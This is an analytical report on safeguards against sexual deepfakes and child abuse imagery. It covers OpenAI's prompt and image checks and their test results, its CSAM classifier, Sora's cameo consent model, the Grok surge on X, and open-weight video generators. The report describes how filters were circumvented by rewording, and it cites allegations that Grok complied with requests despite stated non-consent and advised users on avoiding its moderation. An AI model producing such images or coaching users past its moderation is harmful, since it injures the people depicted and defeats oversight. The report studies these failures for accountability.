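An image model trained on filtered data can still generate much of what its developer wanted to prevent. The provider of a closed model can block some of this content by checking every request and every generated image. OpenAI has done so since DALL-E 2, and the system cards for its newer generators describe the checks and give some test results.

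The newer generators also increase the risk of deepfakes. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into its chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) listed the ability to transform one image into another among the new risks, since users could now upload a photograph and ask for a changed version. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026, version 2.5 in September and version 2.6 in November. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) both warn that, without safeguards, more realistic images would allow more convincing sexual deepfakes of real people.

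### One request through the system

Suppose a user uploads an ordinary photograph of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to turn it into a sexual picture.

According to OpenAI's account of its child-safety work, the company checks uploads for CSAM by hash matching and with a classifier made by Thorn. The photograph passes both checks because it contains no CSAM.

Next, a language model in Images 2.5 compares the user's request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. Images 2.0 used classifiers for this step. The check can catch a harmful purpose that the user states, even if the resulting picture would look innocent on its own. It runs before the picture is generated, so it can't inspect the picture itself.

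If the request gets through, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines everything sent to the generator. The system analyses uploaded pictures and instructions together, which is essential for edits. A holiday photo and a request to change someone's clothes may each seem harmless, but together they can show that the user wants to undress a particular person.

The generator then makes a picture, which may be harmless. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that reasons about the request before making the picture, and OpenAI trained it to turn a hostile request into a safe one where it can.

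Finally, the safety reasoning model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This is the only stage that can catch nudity the user didn't ask for. OpenAI also monitors use afterward, so it may notice when a user rewords a refused request 20 times, a pattern that checking each request separately would miss.

None of these stages can tell whether the colleague agreed to the picture.

A reasoning model is slower and more expensive to run than an ordinary classifier, and it doesn't always perform better. In a technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content by reasoning from a written policy, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. On one set of text-moderation examples, the company's internal safety reasoner had an F1 score of 82.8%, almost the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's 82.9%. Those tests used text,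 so they don't measure how well the image monitor works.

### What the two layers caught in Images 2.0

OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures that break its rules on sexual content, violence and other subjects. An automated grader judged each resulting picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then tested whether the prompt check or the image check would have stopped each violating picture. The system card gives totals for each check, from which readers can calculate the overlap.

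| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Recall of the two checks together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

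The thinking-mode column has more pictures because OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts again when the first run produced too few violations to measure recall well.

The image check was the stronger of the two, but adding the prompt check cut the number of violating pictures missed in standard mode from 87 to 27. If the two checks had failed independently, we would expect about 20 pictures to get past both (685 × 12.7% × 22.8%). The actual number is a little higher, so pictures that one check missed were somewhat more likely than average to be missed by the other. In thinking mode, the expected number is 56 and the actual number is 58, so the checks failed almost independently.

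The two modes let through almost the same share of pictures. Thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures than the standard generator, but the checks missed a larger share of them, one in eight compared with one in 25. The prompt check's recall fell especially sharply, from 77.2% to 47.8%. Presumably the thinking model had already responded safely to the requests with obviously harmful wording, and those that still produced a violating picture were worded less obviously.

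OpenAI says the higher rate of violating pictures in standard mode is not a weakness of the whole system, because the final results are so close. That is fair for these prompts, but if a user learned which requests the thinking model fails to make safe, OpenAI would be relying on the weaker set of checks to stop them.

All of these numbers depend on the grader's judgments. If the grader judges a violating picture acceptable, it counts as a success whether or not the checks blocked it. The grader and the safety monitor are both reasoning models, so they may well miss some of the same violations. If they do, the true recall is lower than 96.1%.

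### Images 2.5 compared with 2.0

Images 2.5 comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI tested both on another set of prompts designed to produce violations, with Images 2.0 as a baseline.

| Prompts | Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Safe picture | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| All | Blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| All | Unsafe picture shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
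| Sexual | Safe picture | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Sexual | Blocked | 89.1% | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| Sexual | Unsafe picture shown | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |

Sunburst appears four times as safe as its predecessor on sexual prompts, but the card's column for the total number of prompts contains no number. The smallest total that fits all nine percentages for sexual content is 193. With that total, Sunburst would have let through one unsafe picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 four.

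One failure against four is weak evidence of improvement. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two models had different outcomes. In the case most favourable to Sunburst, its one failure was also among the four for Images 2.0, so three prompts improved and none got worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25). OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown, overall or in any category, is statistically significant. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but that may reflect a single picture, since one failure in 39 prompts is 2.56%.

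The results do show that OpenAI relies on blocking much more for sexual content than for other subjects. Sunburst produced a safe picture for nearly 88% of the prompts about hate, but for only about 10% of the sexual prompts. The generator or the stages before it can apparently turn a hateful request into something acceptable, but a sexual request usually has to be stopped. Sunburst's safeguards stopped 99.4% of the sexual prompts that did not produce a safe picture, compared with 78% for prompts about wrongdoing such as crime.

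Neither card has a separate result for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A sexual deepfake of a real person could fall under "sexual", but that category also includes pictures that don't depict a real person. The 2.5 card groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and attempts to trick the model, and Sunburst showed an unsafe picture 1.64% of the time across that mixed category. There is also no separate figure for sexual content involving minors, although OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories concerning them.

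### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

OpenAI chose the prompts because they were likely to cause trouble, so 1.09% is not the share of all ChatGPT's pictures that are unsafe. Both cards warn that the results don't represent normal traffic.

In standard mode, Images 2.0 let through 0.87% on the test in its own card and 1.64% on the later test. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of prompts, though OpenAI may also have changed the safeguards in between.

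According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with its products. The 1.09% rate from the test can't be applied to all of them, because nearly all of those requests are for things like logos and birthday cards. Estimating the number of unsafe pictures would require knowing what share of requests resemble the ones in the test, which OpenAI has not published. If it were one in 10,000, and each request produced one picture, about 4,400 unsafe pictures a week would get through. If it were one in 100, about 436,000 would. The test results are also for version 2.5 and may not hold for 2.6.

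However, 1.09% may underestimate how often a determined user would get an unsafe picture. The test used a fixed list of prompts, while a person can see what fails and try something else. Even a user who learned nothing and picked hostile prompts at random would have a 95% chance of getting at least one unsafe picture with 274 prompts, by the same formula as in the experiment with children and glasses.

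In November 2026 OpenAI added a step between refusing a request and closing an account. People who try to find child abuse material through ChatGPT now see a warning about the consequences and information on where to get help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. The pause slows repeated attempts to about one a day, at which rate 274 attempts would take nine months.

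OpenAI attaches information about origin to pictures that pass its checks. Images 2.5 adds C2PA metadata, a standard record of how a file was made, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. The watermark is a backup, since metadata is easily lost when people copy or re-save a picture. These marks don't prevent abuse, but they could help a victim find out which company's model made a fake.

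### Wrongful blocking

Neither card reports how often the system blocks harmless pictures. Without that figure, a low rate of unsafe pictures means little, because a system that refused every request would show no unsafe pictures.

OpenAI could have calculated a false-positive rate from its test of Images 2.0. The grader judged 2,427 of the 3,112 standard-mode pictures acceptable, and the company ran its checks on the same test. But OpenAI didn't report how many of those 2,427 pictures the checks would have blocked. With that number, readers could calculate the checks' precision as well as their recall.

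The later card provides some indirect evidence that the system doesn't simply refuse anything suspicious. More than three quarters of the hostile prompts ended in a safe picture, and that share rose significantly from Images 2.0 to both new models, while the share of blocked prompts fell. But OpenAI labels the column for blocked prompts as unsafe generations, and doesn't explain in the card how it classified requests that it refused before any picture existed. Some of those requests might have produced harmless pictures.

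Testing with hostile prompts would miss most wrongful blocks, which are more likely to affect people making a swimwear advertisement, a medical illustration or a picture of a family at the beach. At more than half a billion pictures a day, wrongly blocking one harmless request in 1,000 would affect about 500,000 requests daily.

### A classifier for unlisted abuse images

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that other organisations can use to find abuse images not yet on any hash list. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it on access-controlled images from past cases. The classifier estimates whether a picture is CSAM and gives a separate signal for whether it may be AI-generated, which OpenAI says no other widely available classifier does.

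OpenAI (2026) published a model card with it, describing the data, the tests and the known limitations. Model cards are ordinary practice for AI models but not for child-safety tools. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have depended on very few classifiers, whose makers disclosed little about how well the classifiers work. Anyone using such a tool had to choose a threshold and decide when to involve human reviewers without knowing how many images it missed.

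OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on pictures that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer pictures while finding about the same number of abuse images. If so, its flags are about 1.9 times (1 ÷ 0.52) as likely to be correct, which matches the company's statement that they were about twice as likely to contain abuse. At least 48% of the old tool's flags must also have been wrong, because the new classifier could drop that many without losing abuse images. Reviewers would therefore see about half as much harmless or irrelevant material while finding about as many abuse images, or less than half if the old tool's precision was already high.

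Early testers outside the company measured different things, so their results are hard to compare.

| Tester | Result |
|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children |

The first result is the precision of only the classifier's highest-confidence flags. The second depends on each company's rules for banning people. The third is recall for one kind of material. A company that sees very little abuse is likely to have precision far below 72%, as Amazon's scan showed.

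The most worrying result in the model card is that the main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed 38.7% of those images, which is 2.5 to 4 times the miss rate for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for revealing the gap and expect it to investigate the cause. They think other child-safety classifiers probably have similar biases, but nobody can check until their makers publish results. The training data might contain too few images of Black children, or the images might differ in quality. The classifier may also have learned from human labels that overestimated Black girls' ages, a bias mentioned in NIST's overview. These are guesses, and they call for different remedies. More training images would help with a shortage but might not correct for biased labels.

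Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that US racial categories don't measure how people look, so the groups are a crude way to find out where the classifier fails. A classifier trained on another collection, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, might perform quite differently.

OpenAI provides the classifier free to organisations it approves. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. ROOST, which makes free safety software, has built the classifier into its review tool, Coop, so that small companies can meet this condition without paying for their own system. The condition is sensible given the error rates, since reviewers in fal's test did not confirm 28% of even the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.

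### Sora 2 and permission to use a likeness

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, along with an app for sharing the videos. OpenAI asked people for permission in advance, which was a more direct way of handling consent than the image generators use.

To appear in videos, users first recorded a "cameo" in the app, speaking and moving their head so that OpenAI could check that the likeness was their own. They could keep the cameo to themselves or share it with people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could also see and delete videos that other people made with it, and withdraw permission. To stop users from bypassing this check with a picture of somebody else, Sora did not at first accept uploads of realistic images of people.

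This is an improvement on a nudity filter, which has no information about consent. A stranger who found a few photos of someone on a social network could not put that person into a Sora video just by uploading the photos. The restriction on uploads also ruled out harmless uses, such as animating a family photograph.

In October 2025 a Business Insider journalist who had allowed everyone to use their cameo discovered that strangers had put it in fetish videos. The videos contained no nudity, and a viewer who didn't know the fetish might have found them merely odd.

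Every safeguard could have worked as designed here. The likeness was genuine, the journalist had agreed to let strangers use it in videos, and there was no nudity for an output filter to detect. But the journalist had not agreed to appear in sexual videos, and Sora's main setting recorded who could use a likeness but not for what purpose.

A filter for fetish content would have to recognise a sexual purpose in a scene that may contain nothing explicit. The same scene could be a joke in one video and sexual material in another, and the other videos on the maker's account may show which it is. A person reviewing the whole account would be more likely to catch this than a check on a single request or clip. Blocking every scene that might appeal to a fetish would remove many innocent videos.

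That same month, OpenAI let people add written instructions about how others could use their cameo, for example to keep it out of political videos. The instructions make consent more specific, but people have to anticipate the misuse, and few would have thought to rule out a fetish they had never heard of. Having people approve each user of their cameo, or each video before anyone else can see it, would be safer, but it would remove much of the appeal of an app built around casually putting other people in videos.

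Deleting a video afterwards offers limited protection, since someone may already have watched or saved it. Legal protection is also uncertain, because the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* covers intimate depictions and probably doesn't apply to a video that shows a clothed person and seems sexual only to some viewers.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down, closing the app in April and the service for developers in September.

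## Grok's image editing since December 2025

In December 2025, Elon Musk's companies added a button to pictures on X, his social network, that let users edit them with the AI chatbot Grok, including pictures posted by strangers. Around the new year, people used Grok to produce millions of sexualised images, mostly of women and some of children. By contrast, OpenAI's Sora 2 did not accept uploads of realistic pictures of people when it launched in September 2025.

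The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (June 2026) gives a detailed official account. The report, published under Canada's private-sector privacy law, covers xAI, which develops Grok, and X Corp., which runs X. SpaceX has owned both companies since February 2026. The Commissioner relied mainly on the companies' written answers and public information, so the findings are stronger on what the companies planned and did than on how well their filters worked.

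### Three ways to use one image generator

People can use Grok's image generator by tagging the @Grok account in a public conversation on X, by opening a chat with Grok inside X, or through a standalone app and website. When tagged, @Grok posts the picture in the conversation as a reply, which is public by default. Other people can see pictures from the chat or the standalone service only if the user shares them.

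The table follows the account that the companies gave the Commissioner.

| Date | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| March to April 2025 | Let users ask @Grok for new images and then, about a month later, for edits of existing ones |
| July 2025 | Introduced Grok Imagine, a model that kept a person's face closer to the original photo |
| 23–24 December 2025 | Added an "Edit Image" button to images on X, including other users' images |
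| 28 December 2025 | Started X Corp.'s crisis protocol and began searching for violating posts |
| 8 January 2026 | Blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and limited its image generation to paying subscribers |
| 14 January 2026 | Applied the same block to the chat inside X and the standalone service |

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that let users of Grok's website generate adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Once xAI allowed nudity, its filters had to distinguish real people from invented ones, which is harder than blocking all nudity.

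### The safeguards xAI already had

xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had input and output filters, content moderation and hash lists of known CSAM, including NCMEC's, before the surge. Its acceptable use policy banned the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of people. X Corp. had its own rules, a way for users to report posts, and a process for removing them. On paper, these are much the same safeguards that Stability AI describes for its hosted services.

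The Commissioner concluded from the scale of the misuse that the safeguards were insufficient, but did not measure how often each one failed. Some weaknesses follow from how the methods work. A hash list can't be used to identify a picture that Grok has just made. xAI's filters included classifiers that looked for particular words, and these can easily miss a request that is harmful only because of the photo it refers to. By June 2026 xAI said it was testing a system that considers a request's context. OpenAI already analysed uploaded pictures and instructions together.

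The companies blamed "adversarial users" who deliberately got around the filters with innocent-sounding requests, but AI Forensics says simple, direct requests were enough. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the data report behind the brief, documents @Grok carrying out openly sexual instructions about a picture of a teenager. Some users probably did disguise their requests, but that can't explain why the plainly worded ones worked.

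### Risk assessments that missed a crowd

Both companies had written privacy impact assessments, which are meant to identify a product's privacy risks. X Corp.'s assessment covered Grok's previous image model, and the company did not update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the new model came out. xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, arguing that the account only gave people another way to use existing functions. The Commissioner accepted that the account involved no new data processing, but pointed out that it showed the results to everyone who could see the conversation.

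xAI's assessment did mention that people could use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given the existing safeguards. One of these was a limit on how much people could do without logging in, which made it more likely that xAI could trace misuse to an account and close it.

Closing accounts one at a time suits a small number of persistent offenders. According to the Commissioner, xAI had not considered that a large number of users might make sexualised deepfakes at once. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that @Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, and found that about 8,500 different users had requested them, an average of 2.4 images each. The true average must be higher because the sample left out many images, and not all of the requests were harmful. Even so, the figures suggest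 that there were many users and that most of them made only a few pictures, so closing their accounts individually would be slow.

### How the design encouraged misuse

On X, someone making a sexual deepfake with Grok could use a photo already in the conversation, whereas most tools require them to find a photo of the victim, save it and upload it to another service. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok were replies to other posts, and that in 97.5% of these replies the person tagging @Grok had not written the original post. People therefore mostly used @Grok on what others had posted, though the figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions.

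@Grok had been able to edit photos since about April. The edit button made this even easier, but it is hard to measure how much of the harm it caused. The button sent users to Grok's website, where the edited pictures stayed private unless users posted them, so most counts of @Grok's pictures leave out those made with the button.

The timing also suggests that a post by Musk, and the imitation that followed, probably did more than the button to cause the public surge. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* analysis, reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The button had been available for most of the first period. Musk's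 post and the imitation could increase the numbers this way only because anyone on X could join in at once.

Grok automatically posted each picture under the victim's own post, which humiliated her in front of her followers and made imitation easy by showing other users that the request had worked. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. The numbers aren't equivalent, because a video takes more work than an edited photo and many of Grok's pictures showed swimwear rather than sex. But people on X saw the pictures in ordinary conversations, while the forum's visitors had gone looking for deepfakes.

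Private use may have produced worse images. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that on 8 January the Internet Watch Foundation said it had found on the dark web criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13, allegedly made with Grok. It had found nothing so clearly illegal among the images Grok made on X. Public posting therefore helps explain how many images there were and how many people saw them, but not the most serious abuse.

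### Estimates of the number of images

The Commissioner took no position on how many sexualised deepfakes Grok made, and noted only that the companies did not deny the deepfakes existed. The British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the *New York Times* and AI Forensics made estimates from the pictures that @Grok posted publicly. None of their figures includes pictures that people made privately.

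| Source | Dates of images | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | A sexual position, revealing clothing such as swimwear, or fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
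| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53%; no estimate of the total |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Not stated | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |

CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling this up to all the images that @Grok posted in the period, about 4.62 million, gives

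12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million.

The same calculation with the 101 images of children gives about 23,300. This estimate is less precise because it depends on so few images. Its 95% confidence interval, which covers only sampling error, is about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classifier errors affect the estimate of three million images more than sampling error does. CCDH sorted the images with an OpenAI model that had an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber. If the model missed nothing, that score implies a precision of about 90.5% and a true total of 2.7 million. If it never wrongly flagged an image, its recall was about 90.5% and the true total was 3.3 million. The estimate is therefore fairly reliable if the model was as accurate on the sample as in the test. People also checked the images of children by hand, but presumably only those the model had flagged, so that count may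 leave out some it missed.

The *Times* used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. Its total is lower than CCDH's partly because it left out men and children and covered two fewer days. The *Times* count is a useful independent check because CCDH and Musk are opponents. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its earlier research on X, and a court dismissed the case.

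CCDH's definition includes swimwear and takes no account of consent, so some of its three million images may show people who asked for them. The figure is therefore not a count of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Likewise, not all of the 23,000 images of children are CSAM in the legal sense, although Vergnolle (2026) calls them that in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. A picture of a child in a bikini may not meet the US definition, but it can still be degrading and harmful.

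AI Forensics' first sample gives a lower rate for children than CCDH's 0.5%. An AI model judged that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger, though not necessarily in a sexualised way. Bouchaud then looked through these and found 30, or 0.15% of the sample, that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. The groups used different criteria, and most of AI Forensics' images came from before the surge.

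### The 126 posts that X removed in Canada

The Commissioner asked X Corp. and xAI how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok had made. X Corp. said that, as of 6 March 2026, it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it could not reliably produce a figure for its standalone service.

The 126 posts are those that someone in Canada reported and X Corp. judged to be violations, while the three million figure is a worldwide estimate of sexualised images, whether or not anyone reported them. Geography alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If only 1% of the three million images had a connection to Canada, there would be 30,000 of them, or about 240 for every post removed. Some of these would have been within X's rules. In other cases, the victim may not have known about the image or may not have expected a report to help.

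Reporting and removal were also too slow for many of the images. Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X a week or more after the group identified them, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

### What the January limits achieved

X Corp. started its crisis protocol on 28 December, but the technical limits on @Grok came 11 days later. CCDH estimates that Grok posted about three million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, after the companies say they had begun to respond. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada called the delay "insufficient and untimely".

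The limits worked on X. The share of @Grok's pictures that showed people in minimal attire fell from 53% to below 10% within two weeks, and the total number of pictures also fell. AI Forensics criticises X for charging for the capability instead of removing it. That is a fair objection to the subscription requirement on its own, since paying doesn't make a deepfake less harmful. But subscribers had made only 22% of the pictures before the change. If they kept making as many, the two changes together cut the number of pictures of people in minimal attire by about 96% (1 − 0.22 × 10 ÷ 53).

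The companies achieved this large drop quickly and without having to train a new model first, which supports the Commissioner's view that they could probably have prevented the surge with better safeguards at launch.

In March, X Corp. told the Commissioner that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, a smaller improvement than AI Forensics reported. The Commissioner objected that the company had not given the original total. X Corp.'s figure may differ from AI Forensics' because the company counted only pictures that broke its rules or compared different months, but nobody outside the company can tell without a baseline. xAI gave no figures for the standalone service.

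xAI said it had applied the block to the standalone service on 14 January, but AI Forensics reported that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. It also analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians. These conversations may not be typical, because outsiders can see them only when users share them. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues wrote that the app and website still let people make sexual content in private. On X, Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

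In February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users warned that the people shown had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). Filters usually have no information about consent, but in these cases users had supplied it.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that such deepfakes were still available later in the year. One Grok video on X showed a woman dancing in a bikini. She had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes of herself. When tested, Google's Gemini refused one request but eventually produced a picture of a celebrity in a giant's hand. Tests like these can prove that a safeguard sometimes fails, but they can't measure how often it fails.

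### What the Canadian Commissioner decided

The Commissioner found that the two companies had broken the law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes, both because they lacked valid consent and because a reasonable person would consider the purpose inappropriate.

The companies mainly argued that users decide what to make and so bear the primary responsibility. They also argued that people use the tools for personal and artistic purposes, which are exempt from the consent requirement. The Commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. The companies admitted that they had no process for getting consent from the people depicted. The Commissioner acknowledged that such a process might be impractical on a general-purpose service, but concluded that in that case the companies needed safeguards strong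 enough to stop sexualised deepfakes altogether.

Users who make deepfakes are also to blame, but this reasoning puts the burden on the companies because only they could decide whether an edit button should work on strangers' photos or whether @Grok should post its pictures automatically. The Commissioner did not find that the companies had intended the misuse. Both denied intending it, and the Commissioner accepted that they had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator.

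The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they showed that its safeguards were sufficient. They refused, saying they had already taken further steps. xAI had improved its detection of children and of requests to remove clothing, and had ended free use of the main image tab in the standalone service. The companies agreed to the other recommendations, including yearly audits by an independent third party and regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards. They also promised quarterly reports with statistics.

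The Commissioner therefore left the case unresolved, because the companies had described new safeguards without showing that they worked. The office can't issue orders or impose fines under current law, according to a news release from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026). If the promised statistics include a baseline and the Commissioner publishes them, outsiders could judge the safeguards much better from them than from the claim about halving violations.

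### Lawsuits over who is responsible

In July 2026 xAI sued a user it accused of making CSAM with Grok. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes the suit as the first of its kind. By November SpaceX was suing at least two people in the US. Such suits may deter some offenders, but they can reach only a tiny share of the thousands of people who used @Grok in this way, and they don't settle whether the company made misuse too easy.

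More than a dozen individuals have sued SpaceX over sexual images that they say Grok made of them as adults or minors. In Britain, the lawmaker Jess Asato is suing SpaceX, which argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's privacy. The Canadian Commissioner took the opposite view, finding that a picture of an identifiable person is personal information even if what it shows is false. British courts apply different law and don't have to follow that finding.

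On 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over Grok's images. Both sued under consumer protection law, accusing the companies of misleading people about Grok's safety. Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). Oregon wants the company to give up its profits from the tool (Nanguneri, 2026, *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*).

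The states' allegations go further than the Canadian findings. Virginia claims that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Virginia also says that its investigators found Grok's moderation inconsistent and that the chatbot advised users on how to avoid it. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, adequate filters and independent evaluation. xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that it had filters, so Oregon's claim about them may depend largely on what counts as adequate.

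Oregon's complaint cites an increase in CyberTipline reports as support for its claims about Grok, but this evidence is ambiguous. Silverman reports that xAI and X Corp. together sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. X Corp.'s reports can concern anything that people post on X, and both companies were searching for violating content more actively in January, which would have increased the number of reports even if the amount of abuse had stayed the same.

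The company replied on X without directly addressing the lawsuits. It said that people had made the material by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that its classifiers now check every request and every finished image, but it gave no error rates. It also said its protections were designed to refuse "explicit" images of minors or real people, which is narrower than X's January promise to block pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* that both state cases were still unresolved on 2 December.

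### Other regulators

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began its own investigation. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October.

In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's investigation still appeared to be open on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a "critical stress test" of the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. An EU ban on nudification tools had just taken effect, and Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed new rules or only better enforcement of existing ones.

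Enforcing the existing act may not be enough, because it applies to X as a platform. AI Forensics noted in January that the act did not cover Grok's own website and app, so a decision against X might not affect the service with the most explicit pictures.

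## Open-weight video generators and the sites that host them

When people misused Grok, xAI could restrict it for every user at once, but nobody can do this to a video generator that people have already downloaded. Its developer can only build safeguards into the model before release, and the websites that distribute it can only decide what to host.

Kamachee and colleagues studied ten popular open-weight video generators and concluded that video was repeating the history of Stable Diffusion. A few models, led by Alibaba's Wan 2.x, had become the main tools for making adult video, and their developers had published very little about preventing abuse.

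### Counting adult videos

The researchers looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat servers but could not count results for each model on most of them, so they used six Reddit forums (three for AI art in general and three for adult AI content), CivitAI and an archive of CivitAI's models. They searched for each model's name and counted adult and ordinary results separately. They left out image generators that people adapt to make video, although these account for a substantial share of AI videos online.

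To adjust for popularity, the team divided each model's share of the adult results by its share of the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means people used the model disproportionately for adult content. On Reddit the ratio was 1.39 for Wan 2.x and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. LTX-Video and Tencent's HunyuanVideo also had outsized shares of adult content.

This method is rough because a post can mention a model without containing a video made with it, and some model names are common words. For example, a search for Nvidia's Cosmos can match a picture of outer space, which would add to the model's ordinary results and lower its ratio. A ratio of 1.04 is too close to 1 to mean much.

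The team also measured Grok Imagine, a closed model that allows adult video. It accounted for 12.7% of the adult results, and its ratio of 0.58 implies about 22% of the ordinary ones. But the team collected its data in November 2025, a month before the surge of sexualised images on X. A low ratio can't show that a model is safe if its owner is about to make misuse much easier.

### From adult content to NCII

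Kamachee and colleagues used adult content as a proxy for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), as they did in their counts for Stable Diffusion. They assumed that a model popular for one would be popular for the other. Cartoon pornography could weaken that link, but they saw no sign that people used any of the ten models disproportionately for it. The proxy is still imperfect, because many realistic adult videos show no real person or show someone who consented.

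Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) came closer to counting NCII itself in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. They studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photographs and ask others to make sexual images from them. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 sexual fakes, including 8,203 videos. A commercial detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, the next most common model. Wan's lead on this board suggests that adult content was a reasonable proxy for NCII, at least for identifying the most misused model.

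Even this count assumes that all 8,203 videos were non-consensual, based on the board's purpose. The team checked 200 of them and found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content.

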